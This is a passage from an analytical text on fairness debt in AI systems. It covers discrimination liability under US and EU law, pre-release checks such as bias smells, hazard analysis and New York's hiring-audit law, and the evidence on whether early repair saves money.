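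EU law raises similar problems. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers couldn't keep charging men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference. EU countries can allow positive action to offset past disadvantages, but in employment the court has rejected automatic, unconditional preference for women. Article 4a of the AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to correct bias, but it doesn't clearly permit them to judge applications from each ethnic group by a different rule.

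### Who pays

Discrimination law mainly applies to the employer or lender that makes a decision, so when a developer sells a biased model, its customer may be the one sued. The Workday case could change this in hiring, and the AI Act will place duties directly on providers. A contract can still shift much of the cost from one company to the other, and a small employer buying software from a large supplier may have little power to negotiate.

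The law also limits how much victims can recover. A person who proves disparate impact under Title VII can get lost pay or an order to change the practice, but not punitive damages or damages for distress. In a class action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Borrowers can also claim their actual losses, but it is often hard to prove how much a refused loan cost them.

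EU fines can be much larger, but they go to public budgets. The AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation, although they may have claims under the GDPR or national equality law. The EU's new product liability rules cover software released after 9 December 2026. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

The law penalizes developers for some of their ethics debt, most predictably when they misuse data or lack records that a regulator can demand. Enforcement is less reliable when a model rejects too many people from one group, because someone must discover the pattern and prove it. Even successful cases may bring each person little money. The iTutorGroup settlement covered more than 200 applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each. Dutch parents received far more, but taxpayers paid for it.

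## How to find problems early, and whether that saves money

Fines, settlements and compensation usually come after a system has harmed people. A team that looks for ethical faults before release can prevent some of that harm. Many authors also say that early checks save money, but they are much more confident about this than the evidence justifies.

### What each check can catch

| Practice | When a team uses it | What it can catch | What it can miss |
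|---|---|---|---|
| Written fairness requirement | Before design | A gap that nobody would otherwise measure | Groups that nobody named |
| Datasheet and model card | During data collection and before release | Missing groups, unclear labels, unsuitable uses | Faults that nobody tested for |
| Test that blocks a release | Before every release | A gap above an agreed limit | Faults in the labels, groups too small to measure |
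| Hazard analysis | While planning, and after changes | Unfairness in the human steps around a model | Informal habits that nobody describes |
| Impact assessment | Before first use | Harm to people who never use the system themselves | Effects that appear only in use |
| Outside audit | Before or after release | Faults that insiders overlook or would rather not report | Anything the auditor can't access |
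| Monitoring | After launch | Changes in the applicants or the decisions | Harm done before the alarm |

A fairness requirement is useful only if a test can show that a system fails it. "The model must treat applicants fairly" gives a tester nothing to measure. The bank could instead require that, among past borrowers who repaid, the model's refusal rate for women be at most 3 percentage points higher than its rate for men, measured on at least 500 people of each sex. Engineers can then set the release software to reject any version that breaks the limit. Deng and colleagues report that some leading companies already set risk thresholds that AI products must meet before deployment, but they warn against leaving all the work to this last step, when there may be no time to fix what the test finds.

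A datasheet describes a dataset, including how people collected it, whom it covers and what the labels mean. A model card describes a finished model, its intended uses and its results for different groups. Filling in either one can expose a fault. More companies now use such forms, but Deng and colleagues found that standards differ between teams, that it is often unclear who should update the documents, and that models change faster than their descriptions. The documents also tend to cover test results better than early choices such as what the model should predict, which is where the hospital algorithm that predicted spending went wrong.

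An impact assessment is meant to identify whom a system could affect, and how, before anyone relies on it. Deng and colleagues describe a template that researchers designed with developers and compliance specialists. Its users liked that it matched the EU's AI Act and fitted their existing work.

For monitoring after launch, Huang and colleagues suggest alarms for changes in fairness measures, unusual input data, and a protected group's rejection rate passing a limit set by an expert. Suppose the bank normally rejects 30 percent of minority applicants and the expert sets the limit at 40 percent. With 50 such applicants a week, chance alone would set off the alarm about four times a year, and staff might learn to ignore it. Checking 200 applicants once a month would almost eliminate the false alarms, but a real fault could go unnoticed for weeks.

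### What one debt entry records

These checks produce findings that somebody has to act on. An entry in the team's debt register can connect a finding to a person and a decision. The first entry for the lending model recorded the skipped check and its likely costs. Once someone has compared the two groups, the team could add these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | The model may refuse too many reliable minority applicants |
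| Who may be harmed | Applicants who would have repaid, and their families |
| Owner | The head of lending, who can delay the release |
| Evidence | 30 errors among 100 minority applicants and 60 among 900 others; wrongful refusals not yet counted separately |
| Review date | 1 March, or the next retraining if that comes sooner |
| Trigger for action | Block the release if wrongful refusals differ by more than 3 points; after launch, investigate any monthly rejection rate above 40 percent |

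The trigger matters because a team under pressure will find it easier to argue about whether a 7-point gap is acceptable than to admit that the gap exceeds a limit agreed in January. The evidence field should also include what nobody has measured yet. Here, the 30 errors could be mostly wrongful refusals or mostly bad loans, which would need different repairs.

### Six warning signs

Programmers use the term "code smell" for a pattern, such as the same code pasted in many places, that suggests a deeper problem without proving one. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, August 2026) extended the idea to fairness. The study covered four projects at a software company with headquarters in Brazil and about 1,200 employees. The projects were a translator for Brazilian Sign Language, a simulation and prediction system for an oil and gas company, a trial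 of language models in education, and a robotic lipstick applicator for people with motor or visual impairments.

The researchers gathered accounts from 25 data scientists, designers, programmers, testers, researchers and managers between 1 June and 5 July 2024. Most gave interviews of 17 to 35 minutes, and three answered in writing because their organisation restricted recordings. The researchers also read testing documents from the oil and gas project and followed two of the company's chat groups, returning to them in 2025 and 2026. They sorted what they found into six bias smells:

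| Bias smell | What a colleague might notice |
|---|---|
| Context oversimplification | All training pictures show people against a plain background |
| Dataset imbalance | One group or category has far fewer examples than the rest |
| Metrics inadequacies | The team reports overall accuracy and nothing else |
| Ad hoc testing | Nobody has planned a fairness test, or the test data closely resemble the training data |
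| Individual diversity unawareness | The requirements assume that all users are alike |
| Homogeneous team composition | Everyone who could question an assumption has a similar background |

One participant described a model that reached 90 percent accuracy while getting an entire category wrong. Another said that converting training images to black and white made the system work but might cause trouble later. Neither example is surprising, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier work had discussed several of these problems separately. The list is mainly useful because it gives testers names for the problems, so they can say "this looks like context oversimplification" in an ordinary review without accusing a colleague of building a discriminatory product.

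The study shows which signs people said they recognise, but not how well those signs predict unfairness, because the researchers didn't compare the signs found during development with the finished systems' results. Twenty of the 25 participants were white, all 25 came from projects at one company, and the interviewers read out a list of eight kinds of bias, which may have shaped the answers. Two of the three researchers had helped to introduce the concept of fairness debt. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, the 2024 paper by de Souza Santos and colleagues, covers the same projects in the same weeks, so it isn't independent confirmation.

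### Hazard analysis for fairness

Safety engineers often analyse hazards before a system exists, by listing conditions that could lead to an accident and deciding how to control them. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted this method to unfair treatment. An analysis has four steps:

1. Draw the whole process, including the people, the software and every decision.
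2. Look at each part of the drawing for ways in which it could treat someone unfairly.
3. Rate each hazard's impact and likelihood, and combine them into a level of risk. A high-impact hazard that is likely to occur counts as high risk, and the same hazard counts as medium risk if it is rare.
4. Write a requirement that would prevent the unfair outcome, detect it or make up for it.

Analysts also record differences in treatment that they consider justified, so that others can challenge them later.

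Broccia and colleagues first presented the method to two groups of six academics, using an invented recruitment process as an example. The academics found the method clear but thought the ratings were subjective. The researchers then applied it to hiring at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a Swiss university school with about 150. They interviewed the manufacturer's human resources director and two human resources staff at the school, drew each process, had it checked, and searched it for hazards.

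They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Many had nothing to do with a trained model. For example, managers could tailor a job description to a candidate they already had in mind, and tired reviewers could judge the last applications differently. Some involved generative AI in less obvious ways. If the school writes its interview questions with a language model, candidates who practise with the same model may have an advantage.

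Two analysts searched each process separately before comparing notes. Only 7 of the 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 at the school appeared on both lists. Either analyst working alone would have missed between two and six of the hazards in each process. This is a good reason to use at least two people, but it also shows how much the results depend on who does the search.

The staff accepted most of the hazards the analysts had identified but corrected some. The analysts had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking the hiring process, and one manager replied that she was, at least for professorships. School staff also pointed out informal arrangements missing from the drawing. At the manufacturer, the director agreed that the layout of a CV could influence reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal for the company.

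The study can't show that hiring became fairer, because neither organisation put the proposals into practice as part of it. Some of the researchers had developed the method themselves, and the team interviewed no job candidates. They also left the reliability of the risk ratings to future work. The study does support the more modest conclusion that outsiders can use the method on a real process and find problems that the people running it consider worth discussing.

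### An assistant for testers

Johnson and colleagues built their chat assistant, Bita, for software testers who aren't experts in machine learning. A tester describes a system in ordinary language. Bita then searches a collection of fairness research and passes the relevant extracts to a commercial language model, which lists biases the system might have, comments on a test plan or writes a brief for an exploratory test.

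The researchers tried all three tasks on the sign language translator and the lipstick applicator, which also appear in the bias smells study. For the applicator, Bita suggested testing different skin tones, asymmetrical faces, poor lighting and low-resolution cameras. These are sensible suggestions, but the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and didn't test Bita with professional testers. They also didn't measure how many suggestions were wrong, or whether a tester with a printed checklist would have thought of the same things.

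Bita comes out ahead in a comparison with 42 existing tools, partly because the criteria include having a chat interface. The counts are also inconsistent, with 39 of the tools detecting bias and 14 evaluating tests according to the text, but 22 and none according to the accompanying table. The paper is more convincing about why testers seldom use the older tools, many of which are poorly documented, have broken software dependencies or require specialist knowledge.

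### Outside audits and the New York law

An outside auditor has less reason than a product team to overlook a fault, but independence can be hard to secure. Deng and colleagues point out that a company that commissions an audit also chooses what the auditor examines and on what terms. When several companies build a product together, the one that wants the audit may not have the personal data needed for it.

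Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can keep using a tool that advances women at 70 percent of the rate for men, unless another law forbids it.

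In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

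Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Neither investigation measured whether the audits had made hiring fairer, which would be hard to do with so few published reports.

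### Usable tools and changed systems

Most of this evidence is about whether people can use a practice and whether they like it. Bita produced plausible advice, the hazard analysis raised issues for managers to consider, and practitioners recognised the bias smells. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which product teams said a Google guidebook had revealed risks to customers that the teams had overlooked. That is closer to evidence of an effect, but it still relies on the teams' own accounts.

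Measurement by outsiders has the strongest record of being followed by changes to the system. The face analysis programs tested in *Gender Shades* improved after publication, and the hospital algorithm's manufacturer tried out a better label. In both cases, outsiders measured a gap and the company could act on it. But these cases are famous partly because they went well, and nobody knows how many audits led to no change.

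#### When the checklist replaces the change

Critics of checklists and audits, like some AI practitioners, worry that a company can appoint a committee, complete every form and still release the same product. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and compare it with the sociologist Lauren Edelman's findings on how American employers responded to discrimination law. The employers set up formal procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed at work.

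Defenders of checklists can reply that without one there may be no record at all, and that badly designed checklists should be rewritten. Deng and colleagues recommend asking companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk, which is harder to fake than ticking boxes. They also cite a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their own work, which earlier studies rarely found.

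The reply is reasonable, but each company needs to support it with evidence. A simple measure is how often a check has delayed, changed or stopped a release. If a company has completed 200 assessments and none of them changed anything, either its products were already unusually good or the assessments are only for show.

### Is early repair cheaper?

The argument for early repair comes from ordinary software. One wrong sentence in a list of requirements can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions. Correcting the sentence takes a minute if somebody notices the mistake before that work begins. After release, a team has to find and change everything that depends on it.

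*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the evidence for the belief that software problems cost more to fix the later they are found. Researchers first reported this effect in 1976, when programmers still used punched cards. The best-known chart, from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, shows repair costs rising steeply with delay. The book drew on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Nearly every later citation that Menzies and colleagues followed led back to it or to related works. They found only nine sources based on real projects, often with data that nobody can check any more.

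The figures in those and other reports vary widely. At one workshop, participants from Toshiba and IBM said that repairs after delivery of large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones. At a NASA centre, fixing certain minor defects took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Some of Boehm's own data suggested that repair costs rose less steeply in small projects.

Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each fault, they looked at the phases in which the team introduced and fixed it, and how long the repair took. By their demanding standard, an effect was large only if a repair in a later phase took more effort than in all the earlier phases combined. If a repair took one hour during design and two during coding, it would have to take more than three during testing. They found no consistent or substantial increase in repair effort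 in later phases. They suggest that modern tools have made late changes easier, and that the old effect may now occur only in certain kinds of project.

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method from the institute that employed two of the researchers. The researchers argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping, but teams disciplined enough to log every repair may also be better than most at repairs. The study is therefore good evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about badly organised projects.

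#### The same question for fairness faults

Huang and colleagues write that fairness debts build up unnoticed and can become extremely expensive to pay off, but they give no amounts. In the bias smells study, five of the 25 participants linked overlooked bias to extra work such as retraining, and one expected far more effort and cost if a team brought in people from affected groups too late. These are informed opinions from people who do the work. Software engineers were also confident that delay makes ordinary defects more expensive to fix, and the typical respondent agreed when Menzies and colleagues surveyed 30 researchers.

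Neither Huang and colleagues nor the bias smells study compared the hours needed to repair similar fairness faults at different stages. A proper test would record when each of many such faults arose, when the team fixed it and how long the repair took. Without those data, the best guess is that whether early repair saves work depends on the fault. Changing a threshold takes an engineer about as long after release as before it. But if a label is wrong and the right outcome takes three years to observe, a team that starts recording that outcome at launch will have it three years later, while a team that notices the problem in year three must wait another three years. Delay also adds work when other departments start using a score, or when the only person who knows the reason for a choice leaves.

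Simple arithmetic shows what a company would need to know. Let c be the cost of a check, p the chance that it finds a fault, E the cost of an early repair and L the cost of a late one. If the team would otherwise find and repair the fault later, an early check saves work when:

p × (L − E) > c

Suppose a check takes three days and has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault. On average, the check saves labour only if the late repair would take over 15 days longer than the early one. If both repairs take equally long, as the results for ordinary defects suggest they might, the company loses three days on average.

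Like the earlier calculation for five prototypes, this one includes only the company's time. Suppose the fault would make the bank refuse 20 reliable applicants a month and would go unnoticed for a year. If the fault exists, three days of testing would prevent 240 wrongful refusals, or 48 on average given the 20 percent chance. Testing may also spare the bank some lost profit and legal claims, but most of the benefit goes to the applicants.
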